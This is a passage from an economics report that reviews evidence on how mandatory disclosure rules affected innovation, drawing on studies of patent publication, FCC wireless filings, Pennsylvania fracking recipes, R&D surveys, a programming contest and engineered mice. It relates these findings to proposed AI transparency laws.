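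Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, found that the Act both encouraged firms to innovate, by giving them access to other firms' science, and discouraged them, by exposing their business plans. Kim and Valentine later used a measure that, as Hegde and colleagues describe it, divides the average publication delay in a firm's industry by the firm's own delay. If competitors had kept their applications secret for an average of 40 months and the firm for 20, the ratio is 2, and the firm stood to gain more from the Act than it lost. Kim and Valentine found that such firms did more research, while firms that stood to reveal more than they learned did less. A clear leader forced to publish by a disclosure law would be in much the same position as the Act's losers.

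All of these spending estimates are less certain because the Act and the technology crash came within a year of each other. Technology shares peaked in March 2000, and the crash that followed changed research budgets for reasons unrelated to patents. Valentine's result held without high-technology firms, and affected firms did not cut their spending on rent, which they might have done if the crash were the cause. Hegde and colleagues found that the most and least affected firms had similar trends in research spending before the Act. These checks help, but they cannot fully separate the effects of the Act from those of the crash.

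In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu replied to the Nobel laureates that patenting and research had risen after the Act. However, the laureates were mainly worried about small inventors, and the spending figures come from listed companies with sales of at least $10 million a year. Valentine's results for smaller firms suggest that the laureates may have been partly right. This matters if an AI disclosure law covers start-ups as well as the largest developers, which have more staff to read what others publish and more computing power to use it.

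A more basic reason not to apply the 4% figure to AI is that patents protect the inventions in these studies from copying, whereas most AI training methods have no such protection. A competitor that reads about one can use it immediately. The studies are therefore better evidence about follow-on innovation than about imitation. A law that made AI developers publish their methods could discourage research even though the Act, on balance, may not have.

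The Act also mostly changed when information came out, not whether it did. An 18-month wait before publication may be short for a drug that takes a decade to develop, but an AI training method would probably be out of date by then, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Publishing the method after 18 months would therefore harm the developer much less than publishing it on release day.

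Kim found that the firms with the most to lose also changed the wording of their patents to hide signals about their business. How much readers learn then depends on whether anyone objects to vague wording. *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation* (Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that some US examiners are stricter than others about how well inventors must explain their inventions, and that applicants do not choose their examiner. Patents from lenient examiners had poorer explanations and led to significantly less follow-on innovation. Two AI disclosure laws with identical wording could likewise have different effects if one regulator sent vague documents back and the other accepted them.

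## Evidence from regulatory filings on wireless devices and fracking fluids

Rules that make companies file technical documents with a safety regulator resemble AI transparency laws more closely than patents do, because a company gets no exclusive rights in return, only permission to sell its product or carry on its work. Economists have studied two such rules in detail. In 1998 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, put companies' documents about wireless devices online. In 2012 Pennsylvania made gas companies publish the recipes of the fluids they pump into shale wells.

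The FCC checks that devices do not interfere with one another, and Pennsylvania was responding to fears about polluted water. Neither regulator was trying to help competitors, but most of the technology was unpatented, so competitors who read about it were usually free to use it.

### Wireless documents go online

Before a company can sell most devices that emit radio waves, it has to show the FCC that they meet technical limits. It submits photographs of the inside and outside, circuit schematics, a parts list, a technical description and test results. In the late 1990s this applied to products such as pagers, hearing aids, mobile phones and alarm systems. Anyone could read the documents, but only by sending the FCC an individual request. In 1998 the FCC moved applications to a public website, where competitors could download the documents for a new product as soon as it went on sale. Electronic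 filing was voluntary at first, but by April more than 90% of new products had their documents online, and by November nearly all did.

*Government Transparency Affects Innovation* (Trlifaj, 2025) uses the website's records of about 347,000 products, going back to 1981. To find technology that competitors might copy, Trlifaj identified each product that was the first to use a particular combination of radio frequencies, then counted the products that used the same combination in the next five years. In October 1998, for instance, the Control Chief Corporation applied for approval of a crane remote control that worked at 433 to 434 megahertz, a range new to the records. Four more products used that range for similar industrial purposes within five years, one from Control Chief and three from other companies. Seven documents about the original remote control were online, including the schematics.

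Putting these documents online gave new information to competitors but not to the originator. Trlifaj therefore compared the change in competitors' reuse with the change in the originator's, a form of difference-in-differences. Suppose that before 1998 a new combination appeared, on average, in five later products from competitors and one from the originator. If the averages afterwards are 12.8 and 1.2, competitors' reuse has grown by a factor of 2.56 and the originator's by a factor of 1.2. Dividing the first factor by the second gives 2.13, so competitors' reuse is 113% higher than if it had grown by the same factor as the originator's.

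The averages in this example are invented, but 113% is Trlifaj's estimate for products filed in the ten years after the change. The estimate for products filed in the first four years is 276%. The effect was largest for products filed in the fourth year and had disappeared for those filed in the eighth.

The table converts some of Trlifaj's coefficients into percentages. The model uses natural logarithms, so a coefficient *b* corresponds to a change of e^*b* − 1. The rows for particular groups of competitors cover products filed in the first four years.

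| Whose reuse | Coefficient | Change in reuse |
|---|---|---|
| All competitors, first two years | 0.869 | +138% |
| All competitors, first four years | 1.323 | +276% |
| All competitors, first ten years | 0.755 | +113% |
| Competitors in the originator's own country | 0.821 | +127% |
| Foreign competitors, early members of the World Trade Organization | 1.239 | +245% |
| Competitors in China | 1.759 | +481% |
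| Competitors in Taiwan | 2.404 | +1,007% |
| American competitors of American originators | 0.389 | +48% |
| Competitors in the same country as a non-American originator | 2.584 | +1,225% |

Trlifaj's text gives 1,325% for the last row, apparently because it does not subtract the starting level.

Trlifaj also compared products filed before and after the change, without using originators as a control group. The main version covers almost two years on either side, which is a wide window for such a comparison. The text gives an estimate of 0.829 and treats it as an increase of 83%, but the table gives 1.185. On a logarithmic scale, these would mean increases of 129% and 227%. Even those percentages are doubtful, because the method adds 0.01 to each count before taking the logarithm, so that products with no reuse can be included. Going from no reuse to one reuse then raises the logarithm by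 4.6, while going from one to two raises it by only 0.7. The result therefore depends mainly on how many combinations competitors reused at all. Other versions in the table range from 0.63 to 3.29. All of them are positive, which supports the claim that reuse rose, but they give little indication of how much.

A competitor that reuses a frequency combination could be imitating the originator or building something new. Trlifaj used the FCC's product classes as a rough test. Reuse rose by similar amounts in the original product's class and in other classes, so some competitors seem to have put the technology to a different use. New and established companies increased their reuse about equally. When the originator was American, foreign competitors' reuse rose more within the same class (235%) than outside it (130%), as we would expect if many of them were making copies. Trlifaj warns, however,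 that the data are too limited for firm comparisons of this kind. The classes are also an imprecise measure, because a company that puts a familiar radio into a new kind of household appliance changes class without necessarily inventing much.

### Trade, faster approvals and a growing industry

The large increases in Taiwan and China might have had little to do with the FCC's website. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 and Taiwan in 2002, and American imports increased. Trlifaj follows each product for five years, so even the counts for products filed in 1998 run into 2003. The estimated effect is also largest for products filed around 2002. If Taiwanese companies were selling more of everything in the United States, their reuse of American frequency combinations would rise while reuse by the American originators stayed the same, and the difference would be mistaken for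 an effect of the website.

To account partly for freer trade, Trlifaj leaves out firms from China and Taiwan, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. A stricter test includes only American competitors of American originators, since freer trade should affect both in much the same way. Their reuse rose by 48%, but if the website had no effect, an estimate at least that far from zero would still occur about 8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the headline figures suggest. The effect may be larger for competitors elsewhere, since Trlifaj suggests that American firms could already get much of the information in other ways and so would have learned less from the website.

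Competitors abroad might also have gained more because they had better complementary assets, such as factories that already made similar devices. Trlifaj's data do not include factories or staff, so they cannot separate this explanation from the effects of trade.

The FCC changed its equipment approval rules in 1998 as well as its website. According to the official summary in the Federal Register (1998), the same order simplified the approval process and deregulated some equipment so that products could reach the market faster. A notice that June, also in the Federal Register (1998), explains that manufacturers could now approve many types of device themselves. The FCC's *Equipment Approval Procedures Streamlined to Increase Speed to Market* followed in December, and its full title adds the aim of reducing barriers to international trade. Trlifaj excluded the deregulated devices, and faster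 approval helps an originator's next product as much as a competitor's. But lower barriers for foreign companies would help an American originator's foreign competitors more than the originator, which is another reason to give most weight to the comparison among American firms.

Even that comparison is imperfect, because the originator is a single company while "competitors" means every other company in the records. If the number of wireless companies doubled, competitors' reuse might double without anyone reading a document. Trlifaj found no sign of such a trend in the three years before the change. Steady industry growth also would not easily explain an effect that disappears by the eighth year, though a temporary boom around 2000 could produce a rise followed by a fall.

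A count of products doesn't measure their value, since a phone that sells millions of units counts the same as a crane control that sells fifty. Companies may also choose the same frequencies because a supplier has started selling a cheap radio chip for them, not because they are copying. Trlifaj's results are reasonable evidence that easier access to the documents led to more similar products, at least for a few years, but they don't measure how much competitors gained or originators lost.

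### Confidentiality claims

Applicants can ask the FCC to withhold documents that contain trade secrets. When Samsung applied for approval of a flip phone in July 2000, it claimed confidentiality for the block diagram, the schematics and the circuit description. Another 32 documents went online, including photographs, test results and the user manual. The share of applications claiming confidentiality rose from 9% in 1993 to 71% in 2003. AI developers can similarly protect themselves by redacting what they file.

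The website probably caused some of the rise in secrecy, but not all of it, since the trend began before 1998. Some companies may have acted early, because the FCC had consulted the public on its plans in 1997 and heard concerns about confidentiality. To isolate the website's effect, Trlifaj compared companies that had a product filed just before the change with those that had one filed just after it. The second group was about 11 percentage points more likely to claim confidentiality in their next application, and about 12 points more likely to have recently applied for a patent. Both estimates are imprecise, and neither is statistically significant when the transition months are left out.

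Trlifaj thinks this growing secrecy explains why the effect on reuse faded. Competitors needed a few years to get used to the website, and originators then learned to hide what mattered. The timing fits, and so does Samsung's choice of documents to withhold, because a competitor can learn more about how to build a phone from its schematics than from its test results. If Trlifaj is right, the FCC's rule spread designs for a while, then mainly photographs, manuals and test data. Under an AI law with a trade secret exemption, developers might likewise disclose less about their training methods as they find out which details their competitors use.

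The documents may instead have become less useful, since by the mid-2000s engineers could find far more technical information elsewhere on the internet. Competitors could also, as before, buy a device and take it apart. Designs may also leak before publication. In 2026 the FCC listed "mitigating intellectual property theft" among its reasons for relying less on certain foreign organisations to test and approve devices.

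The website may have hurt originators. Companies with a product filed just after the change were about 8 percentage points less likely to file another a year or more later, and 11 points less likely after five years or more. Trlifaj suggests that stronger competition drove some of them out of the market. The measure is crude, because a company that merged with another under a new name would count as having left. It is also odd that the gap lasts five years. A company that filed in February 1998 and again that autumn would have had its second product's documents online too, so the two groups soon faced much the same exposure. An 11-point difference seems large for one more product online, unless many of the companies had only one product.

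### Pennsylvania publishes its fracking recipes

To extract gas from shale, companies pump fluid into a well at high pressure until the rock cracks, a process called hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. The fluid is mostly water and sand. Chemical additives, typically 2 or 3% of the fluid, help carry the sand into the cracks, kill bacteria and protect the metal casing from corrosion. The best mixture depends on the rock, and an additive that improves one property can make another worse. Operators, the companies that run the wells, tended to keep their mixtures secret instead of patenting them.

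Some of the chemicals in fracking fluid are toxic, and people living near wells wanted to know what the fluid contained. From February 2011 operators had to report their chemicals to Pennsylvania's environmental regulator, but the reports were hard for outsiders to get. Visitors had to identify the well's permit number and book an appointment three or four weeks ahead, and they could read only about 25 files a day. Subscribers to a state database often waited 18 months or longer for a report to appear. In April 2012 Pennsylvania began requiring operators to post the information on FracFocus, a free public website. Each well's location and gas production were already public, so competitors could now match the chemicals used in a well to its output.

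Researchers usually cannot see information that was secret before a disclosure law, but here they could study the year when the regulator had the recipes and competitors mostly did not. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Viewing?*, obtained the early reports through public records requests and other means. Many were scanned forms with handwritten corrections, and assistants spent about 1,800 hours typing them in. Combining these reports with the FracFocus data gave them 4,862 wells with known recipes and output.

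Operators also varied in how quickly they posted their recipes. After April 2012, half of the recipes appeared within 49 days, but the average delay was 99 days. The posting dates therefore show which earlier recipes the designers of any new well could have read.

To measure copying, Fetter and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of wells was. Let A be the share of the first well's chemicals, by concentration, that the second well also uses, and B the share of the second well's chemicals that the first also uses. The similarity is

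s = AB / (A + B − AB).

If A is 0.7 and B is 0.5, AB is 0.35 and the similarity score is 0.35 / (1.2 − 0.35) = 0.41. Scores range from 0 for wells with no ingredient in common to 1 for wells with the same ingredients. A typical pair of wells scored slightly below 0.5 if they had different operators and above 0.6 if they had the same operator.

Pairs of wells from different operators had more similar fluids when the earlier well's recipe was public before the later well was fractured. Fetter and colleagues attribute this convergence to operators being able to see the earlier recipe, since the comparison allows for the later well's date and the time and distance between the two wells. But similarity scores rose by only 0.009 to 0.013, or 5 to 7% of the gap of about 0.19 to 0.20 between pairs from different operators and pairs from the same operator.

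It is also unclear how reliable such a small estimate is. The 4,862 wells form 11.8 million pairs, and an unusual recipe at one well affects thousands of them. Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes the estimate look far more precise than it is. Fetter and colleagues describe a correction, but according to a table note in the 2020 revision, the corrected figures were still pending.

*Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2021), a later, unfinished draft, found that the convergence was concentrated among neighbouring wells. When the earlier well's recipe was public, wells within 35 kilometres of each other were more similar than wells further apart, by about 0.02. When the recipe was still hidden, being close made no such difference. This makes sense if operators mostly read about wells drilled into rock like their own. It also makes it less likely that the whole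 industry was drifting towards the same mixture, because such a drift should not depend on whether a nearby well's recipe had been posted yet.

Recipes could spread without the website through the contractors that operators hire to design and carry out the fracturing, since one contractor may work for several operators. Fetter and colleagues could identify the contractor for 3,529 wells. Among pairs of wells from different operators, similarity was about 0.10 higher when the wells shared a contractor, roughly eight times the largest estimate for publication. Part of this difference may have nothing to do with learning, since a contractor probably uses many of the same products for all its customers.

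In this smaller sample, however, public recipes were associated with slightly less similarity, by about 0.01. Fetter and colleagues emphasise another result from the same analysis, that sharing a contractor mattered less once a recipe was public. They take this as a sign that operators relied less on contractors for information. They do not explain why the effect of publication changed sign, but it might be because the sample and some of the controls differ from those in the main analysis. An effect this small that also changes direction is weak evidence of copying across the state as a whole, and the results for neighbouring wells are more persuasive.

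### Did copying produce more gas?

Copying a recipe is worthwhile only if the recipe works, so Fetter and colleagues estimated how productive each operator was after allowing for location, fluid volume and the price of gas. They then scored each well by how closely its recipe resembled other operators' recent recipes, giving more weight to the productive operators. Suppose a good operator has a weight of 2 and a poor one has a weight of 1. A well whose similarity is 0.6 to the good operator's recipes and 0.3 to the poor one's scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.5. With the similarities reversed, it scores 1.2. The researchers gave each well one score for recipes that its designers could have read and another for recipes that were still hidden.

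Wells with a high score for public recipes produced more gas. For an otherwise average well run by the operator Hunt in north-eastern Pennsylvania, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this score raised predicted output over the first six months by 29%, from 403,000 to 520,000 cubic feet per foot of well. The same percentile increase in fluid volume raised it by only 16%. Similarity to good recipes that were still hidden had no measurable effect.

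An anonymous referee noticed a problem with using the contrast between public and hidden recipes as evidence of learning. The same fluid in the same rock should release the same amount of gas whether its designers copied the recipe or arrived at it by chance, so it is unclear why a good recipe would help only when it was public.

The 2021 draft proposes that operators learned more than the list of chemicals. An operator who could match a recipe to a successful well nearby might also have copied other choices missing from the data, or known better how to use the mixture. In line with this, Fetter and colleagues found that resembling a good operator's recipe went with higher output only if the recipe was public and the well was in the same region. The state's shale is hard and yields dry gas in the north-east, but is softer and also yields liquids in the south-west. Fetter and colleagues describe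 what the operator picks up as tacit knowledge. If they are right, a document can help an expert reader learn things not written in it, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity.

Operators who follow the public recipes closely may also be improving in other ways, such as by choosing better sites. The estimate depends on how the researchers allow for geology. When they replaced the simple division into regions with an estimate of the gas in the rock under each well, the coefficient for public recipes fell from 0.076 to 0.046. It remained statistically significant, and the result also held when they looked only at wells within 14 months of the new rule. In the 2021 draft, the researchers write that they "do not claim a causal interpretation" of this result. That seems right, so the 29% is better read as an upper guess at the value of copying than as a measurement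 of it.

Long before 2012, competitors could see how much gas each well produced, much as AI developers can see one another's benchmark scores. If the results on output do reflect learning, competitors also needed to see the fluid recipes before they could copy one another.

### Fewer experiments

Unlike Trlifaj, Fetter and colleagues could also observe how often companies tried something new. They compared each recipe with those of the previous 1,000 wells and used an algorithm to sort similar recipes into groups of at least ten. A recipe that did not fit into any group counted as an experiment. Comparing each recipe with those of all earlier wells would have made new recipes seem rarer as the number of old ones grew.

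Experiments made up 6.6% of wells before April 2012 and 3.8% afterwards. Fetter and colleagues conclude that operators had less reason to experiment once others could copy the results. They point in particular to the most productive operators, who cut back sharply while competitors began to follow their experiments more often.

| Operators, by productivity | Experiments before the rule (% of wells) | Experiments after the rule (% of wells) | Other operators' wells that followed, before | Other operators' wells that followed, after |
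|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 7.4% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second quarter | 4.9% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| Third quarter | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.18% | 0.56% |
| Highest quarter | 10.3% | 3.5% | 0.06% | 0.64% |

The pattern across the four groups does not fit this explanation very well. The least productive operators cut back on experiments the most, even though nobody followed their experiments before or after the rule and they had nothing to lose from publication. Operators in the third quartile of productivity experimented slightly more, although others followed their experiments three times as often as before.

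The least productive operators may have run fewer experiments because they could now look up recipes that worked for better operators. Society loses little if a poor operator stops running experiments that nobody else uses. The fall among the best operators is more worrying, but the evidence for it is limited. The method requires 1,000 earlier wells for comparison, so the "before" period covers only seven months, during which the best operators ran just 11 experiments. A few more or fewer would change the 10.3% noticeably.

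The study had no comparison group of similar operators outside the rule, so it cannot rule out that experiments became rarer because the industry had learned which mixtures worked. Adjusting for the price of gas made little difference to the result. The number of chemicals appearing in the data for the first time, a cruder measure of novelty, rose from 65 in 2011 to 96 in 2012 and then fell to 34 in 2014. That looks more like a gradual decline than an immediate response to the rule.

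Secrecy might distort the count too. Pennsylvania let operators withhold ingredients they considered confidential, and the study's tables of chemicals leave these out. If the similarity index also omits them, an operator who kept experimenting but declared the new ingredient confidential would appear to be using an ordinary recipe. The rule would then seem to have caused more copying and fewer experiments when it had really caused more secrecy. Companies in the wireless records made many confidentiality claims when they had the option, so it would be useful to know how often Pennsylvania's operators did.

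The rule could also have changed recipes in the way it was intended to. In separate work, Fetter found that similar disclosure laws led operators to use fewer toxic chemicals. If many operators dropped the same additives because the public could now see them, their recipes would become more alike without anyone copying a competitor. This might explain some of the convergence and some of the fall in experiments, but not why resemblance to public recipes in particular was associated with higher output.

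### Weighing the gains against the losses

Both studies found that followers used documents that regulators had collected for other reasons, although the effects for American wireless companies and the average Pennsylvania well were much smaller than the headline estimates. There is less evidence on originators. Trlifaj measured whether companies claimed confidentiality, applied for patents or stopped filing new products, but had no data on their research. The Pennsylvania study was able to measure experiments because every well tests a fluid recipe and the regulator records each one. No public register lists the training runs that AI developers abandon, so a similar study of an AI disclosure law would need data that companies currently keep private.

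Neither study establishes whether the public was better off. Pennsylvania's operators fractured roughly 1,100 of the wells in the sample each year, so a fall from 6.6% to 3.8% means about 31 fewer experiments a year. Most experiments probably fail, so losing 31 of them may do little harm. But one success could improve thousands of later wells, and losing it might outweigh all the gains from copying. Fetter and colleagues do not attempt this calculation, because they have no good way to value a single experiment. Trlifaj is similarly cautious about the overall effect.

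Pennsylvania's fracking industry is closer to AI in speed than the wireless industry is. Operators designed a well weeks or months before fracturing it, and they could read most new fluid recipes within a couple of months of their use. About 30 operators already had the equipment, staff and contractors to act on what they read, much as the few companies that train frontier AI models can act on one another's technical reports.

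Pennsylvania's two rules also show that a regulator can have access to information without giving everyone else the same access. Fetter and colleagues note that many benefits of disclosure, such as helping emergency crews deal with a spill, would remain if operators gave their recipes only to a competent regulator. The 2011 rule came close to this in practice because the reports were so hard to obtain. But a family living next to a well would then struggle to learn which chemicals to test for in its drinking water, and operators would face less public pressure to stop using toxic ones.

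## Surveys and an experiment on secrecy and the use of disclosed knowledge

Wireless companies claimed confidentiality more and more often, but the FCC's records don't show how much their secrets were worth. Economists have tried to measure the value of secrecy by surveying the people who run industrial research. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research managers in 130 American manufacturing industries. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, put similar questions to 1,478 research laboratories in 1994.

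### What managers say protects their inventions

Levin and colleagues asked managers to score each form of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The questions were about the manager's industry, so that nobody had to reveal their own firm's policies. For new products, patents scored 4.3, behind lead time (5.4) and sales and service (5.6). For new production processes, patents scored 3.5, behind secrecy (4.3) and lead time (5.1). The drug industry was the only one of the 18 best-sampled industries in which most managers rated product patents above every alternative. Levin and colleagues think patents work well in chemistry because anyone can check whether two molecules are identical, whereas lawyers can argue for years about whether parts of two machines do the same job in the same way.

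Cohen and colleagues asked each laboratory, more concretely, to estimate the share of its recent innovations that each method had effectively protected. The laboratories chose from five bands, such as 10 to 40%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Trlifaj considers the communications equipment laboratories, of which only 34 answered, the closest match to the wireless companies in the FCC's records.

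| Form of protection | Products, all industries | Products, communications equipment | Processes, all industries | Processes, communications equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 35% | 26% | 23% | 15% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 47% | 51% | 35% |
| Lead time | 53% | 66% | 38% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 42% | 31% | 34% |
| Manufacturing capability | 46% | 41% | 43% | 41% |

The columns add up to far more than 100% because a laboratory often protects one innovation in several ways. A law that ended secrecy in communications equipment would therefore leave fewer than 47% of new products unprotected, since many of the products that secrecy had protected would still have a head start or a good sales force.

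But a head start might depend on secrecy. In Levin and colleagues' data, managers who rated lead time highly for processes tended to rate secrecy highly too. For products, lead time was strongly linked to sales and service. When Cohen and colleagues analysed individual laboratories, lead time correlated mainly with sales, service and manufacturing capability, but for processes it also correlated partly with secrecy. A method for training an AI model is a process, while the model customers use is a product. If the pattern carries over, publishing the training method might shorten a developer's lead more than publishing a description of what the model can do. These are only correlations between managers' opinions, and both surveys covered manufacturers, not AI developers.

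Secrecy seems to have become more important between the two surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries covered by both, using only the large firms in their own sample. Secrecy was among the top two ways of protecting products in none of these industries in the earlier survey, but in 24 of them in 1994. The surveys used different scales, which could explain some of the change, but a smaller government survey in 1995 used a scale like the earlier one and also ranked secrecy just behind lead time. A communications equipment manufacturer told the researchers that "one advantage of secrecy is it is cheap". A company can also restrict who sees a design much faster than it can build a factory or a sales network.

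Some companies choose not to patent inventions to avoid publishing them. Cohen and colleagues asked each laboratory about the last invention it had decided not to patent, and 24% said the main reason was the information they would have had to disclose. Other companies publish part of an invention so that nobody else can patent it, and keep the rest secret.

Managers may overrate secrecy, since they may credit it for preventing copying when competitors weren't interested in the product. Levin and colleagues surveyed only firms with publicly traded securities, and they suggest that a start-up without a sales force may depend more on its patents than their figures imply.

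### How soon rivals find out

Industrial secrets tend to leak quickly. Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, collected data from 100 American firms. Within 12 to 18 months, rivals generally knew that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process, and within about a year they knew in detail how the result worked.

Levin and colleagues asked how firms learn about a competitor's new products. Managers gave the highest score to doing their own research (5.0), followed by taking the product apart (4.8) and buying a licence (4.6). Hiring the competitor's researchers and reading publications both scored 4.1, patents scored 4.0, and conversations with the competitor's staff scored 3.6. One manager explained that rediscovering what a competitor already knew often helped the firm's other projects too, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that research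 builds the ability to use outside knowledge.

Averages hide large differences between industries. In a group of 43 industries, hiring the innovator's researchers was the best way to learn about a new process (5.1), followed by conversations (4.8). *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that engineers talk to their competitors because much of the know-how they need is so specialised that nobody has published it, and working it out alone is slow and expensive. Engineers at firms that make similar products are the most likely to have it.

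Citations to scientific papers suggest a much slower spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the most common lag between firms is 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. This is consistent with Mansfield, because a firm can understand a rival's product long before it finishes its own work building on it.

Leaks limit the harm that a disclosure law can do to an originator. If rivals would have understood a new method after 12 months anyway, publishing it on release day lets them understand it at most 12 months sooner. If AI methods leak faster than industrial methods did in the 1980s, a disclosure law would shorten AI developers' lead by less than that, though even a few months can matter a lot in AI.

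### Why copying stays expensive

Copying a product takes more than knowing how it works. In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated how much imitation would cost and how long it would take. According to Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, a legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original on average and took about 70% as long.

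These costs include everything needed to bring the imitation to market, including research, a prototype, a factory and the start of sales. Suppose a new pump costs 40 for research and design and 60 for the prototype, tooling and marketing. A competitor with a perfect description of the pump could save most of the 40 but would still need to spend the 60.

Imitation costs varied widely around the 65% average. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, and the imitations were not better products. In many of these cases, the innovator had better know-how from long experience with related products, which Mansfield notes that patents do not disclose. An imitator without that experience has to repeat some of the mistakes the innovator learned from.

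Levin and colleagues' larger survey gives similar results for the cost of duplicating a competitor's innovation. It compares that cost with the innovator's research and development costs only. The table combines the survey's cost bands and time bands, and counts duplication as both expensive and slow in industries where managers thought timely duplication was impossible.

| New product | Industries where duplication costs over 75% of the innovator's R&D | Industries where duplication takes over a year |
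|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 83% | 94% |
| Major, unpatented | 40% | 81% |
| Typical, patented | 34% | 66% |
| Typical, unpatented | 16% | 34% |

Most AI training methods are unpatented, so the second and fourth rows are more relevant. Followers could duplicate a typical unpatented product fairly cheaply within a year in most industries, but a major one usually took longer, even though nobody had a legal right to stop them. Managers most often thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation, and only six to ten a typical one.

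Complicated products can be hard to copy even without legal protection. In guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery, managers rated patents as fairly ineffective but duplication costs as very high. Levin and colleagues think this is because such products are so hard to reverse-engineer. A document explaining how they were made would save a competitor a great deal, so disclosure rules might have their largest effects on products that are complicated but need little special equipment to build.

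There is some direct evidence that a document can make copying cheaper. Patents usually raise the cost of imitation, by a median of 11% for the patented products in the 1981 study, because competitors have to design around them. But for two of the unpatented products, the firms said a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker by revealing information they had kept secret. Levin and colleagues found that managers in two to 14 industries, depending on the type of innovation, said patents reduced the cost or time of duplication. Managers in a disproportionate number of these industries also complained that patents disclosed too much. An AI disclosure law grants no patent, so competitors would not face the added cost of designing around one.

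In the 1981 study, firms said they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patent protection. Most of these were drugs, and excluding drugs, the share was less than a quarter. Mansfield's later survey of 100 firms found that in office equipment, motor vehicles, rubber and textiles, no firm considered patents essential for any invention it had commercialised between 1981 and 1983. Mansfield warns that hypothetical answers like these should be treated with caution. They also concern losing patents while keeping secrecy, so a firm that says it could manage without patents might not say the same about publishing its methods.

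### Do inventors read patents?

Disclosure has no effect if nobody reads the documents. The legal scholar Benjamin Roin argued in 2005 that patent disclosures "play an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers" (benefits to other firms' research). Hegde and colleagues contrast this with a 2017 survey by Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, citing it as evidence that inventors consider patents an important source of technical knowledge.

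The views of managers in Levin and colleagues' survey fell somewhere between the two. They rated patents 4.0 as a way of learning about products, which is in the middle of the scale, but they rated only conversations lower. Managers who found patents useful also tended to learn through licensing. They may have read patents to find technology to license, or to help them use technology they had already licensed, but Levin and colleagues could not tell which.

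American inventors also have a legal reason not to read patents. A US court can award up to three times the normal damages against a company that infringed a patent wilfully, and wilfulness is easier to prove if the company's engineers had read the patent. Trlifaj cites this rule as one complication in using patents to study disclosure. The rule might also make surveys understate how much people read patents, since engineers whose employers discourage it may not want to admit it. Reading a system card or technical report carries much less of this risk.

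Readers may also learn little from patents because inventors choose what to patent. If firms mainly patent what competitors could discover by taking the product apart, and keep everything else secret, competitors will learn little from the patents. Some laboratories avoided patents for fear of disclosure, which suggests that this happens at least sometimes. Roin could therefore be right about patents, and rivals could still learn a lot from compulsory disclosure, which covers things that developers would prefer to hide. The increase in citations after the American Inventors Protection Act suggests that Roin's claim is too strong even for patents, although some of those citations probably came from lawyers.

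### A contest with and without early disclosure

Surveys record what managers believe, and a change in the law usually coincides with other events, such as the technology crash of 2000. An experiment can avoid both problems. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, ran a programming contest with 733 participants on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for prizes. The task was to write software to analyse immune system genes, and a computer scored each entry.

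The researchers divided the participants into matched groups with different disclosure rules. Under intermediate disclosure, competitors could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest. Under final disclosure, solutions stayed secret until it ended.

With intermediate disclosure, fewer people took part and they put in less effort, as we would expect if people work less when others can use their results. But average performance was higher, because participants concentrated on the approaches that were already doing well. With secrecy, participants tried a wider variety of approaches and their results varied more.

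Raising the average does not necessarily improve the best solution. Suppose five programmers working alone would score 90, 60, 50, 40 and 30, an average of 54. If the other four copy the leader's code, the average rises to 90, but the best score is still 90. The value of early disclosure therefore depends partly on whether a good approach has already appeared. If one has, many people refining it may achieve more than many people starting from nothing. Otherwise, early disclosure could steer everyone towards a mediocre approach before anyone finds a better one. Pennsylvania's gas operators also ran fewer experiments after their recipes became public, though the evidence that publication caused this is much weaker there.

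The matched groups make it likely that the disclosure rules caused the differences. But the contest was short, and nobody had to decide whether to fund a five-year research project. Participants also could not claim confidentiality for the most useful documents, as companies did in response to the FCC's website, so only studies of real laws can show how much firms hide.

Copying was also unusually easy in the contest. Participants received working code with a known score and could run it on an ordinary computer. They did not need a factory or have to reconstruct a method from a vague description, so the results probably overstate how much followers would gain from a system card or technical report.

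## Follow-on work when the material itself is released

The programmers in Boudreau and Lakhani's contest could run one another's code immediately. Biologists can use engineered mice and cell lines, which are older parallels to weight files, just as directly. Economists have studied several occasions when such material suddenly became easier to get.

### Engineered mice

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two kinds of engineered mice. Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice have a gene that scientists can switch off in a chosen tissue. Academics needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year, and the company claimed rights over their later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont dropped these terms for academic research in two agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research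 agency. After that, a researcher only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used the agreements as a natural experiment. They linked 2,171 kinds of mouse to the papers that first described them, then counted later citations to each paper. In this field, a citation usually means the citing researchers used the mouse. The agreements covered 130 of the kinds, and the rest served as the comparison group.

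| Later papers citing the mouse | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All papers | +30% |
| First three years after a two-year transition | +22% |
| Fourth year onwards | +43% |
| Papers in 50 leading journals | +41% |
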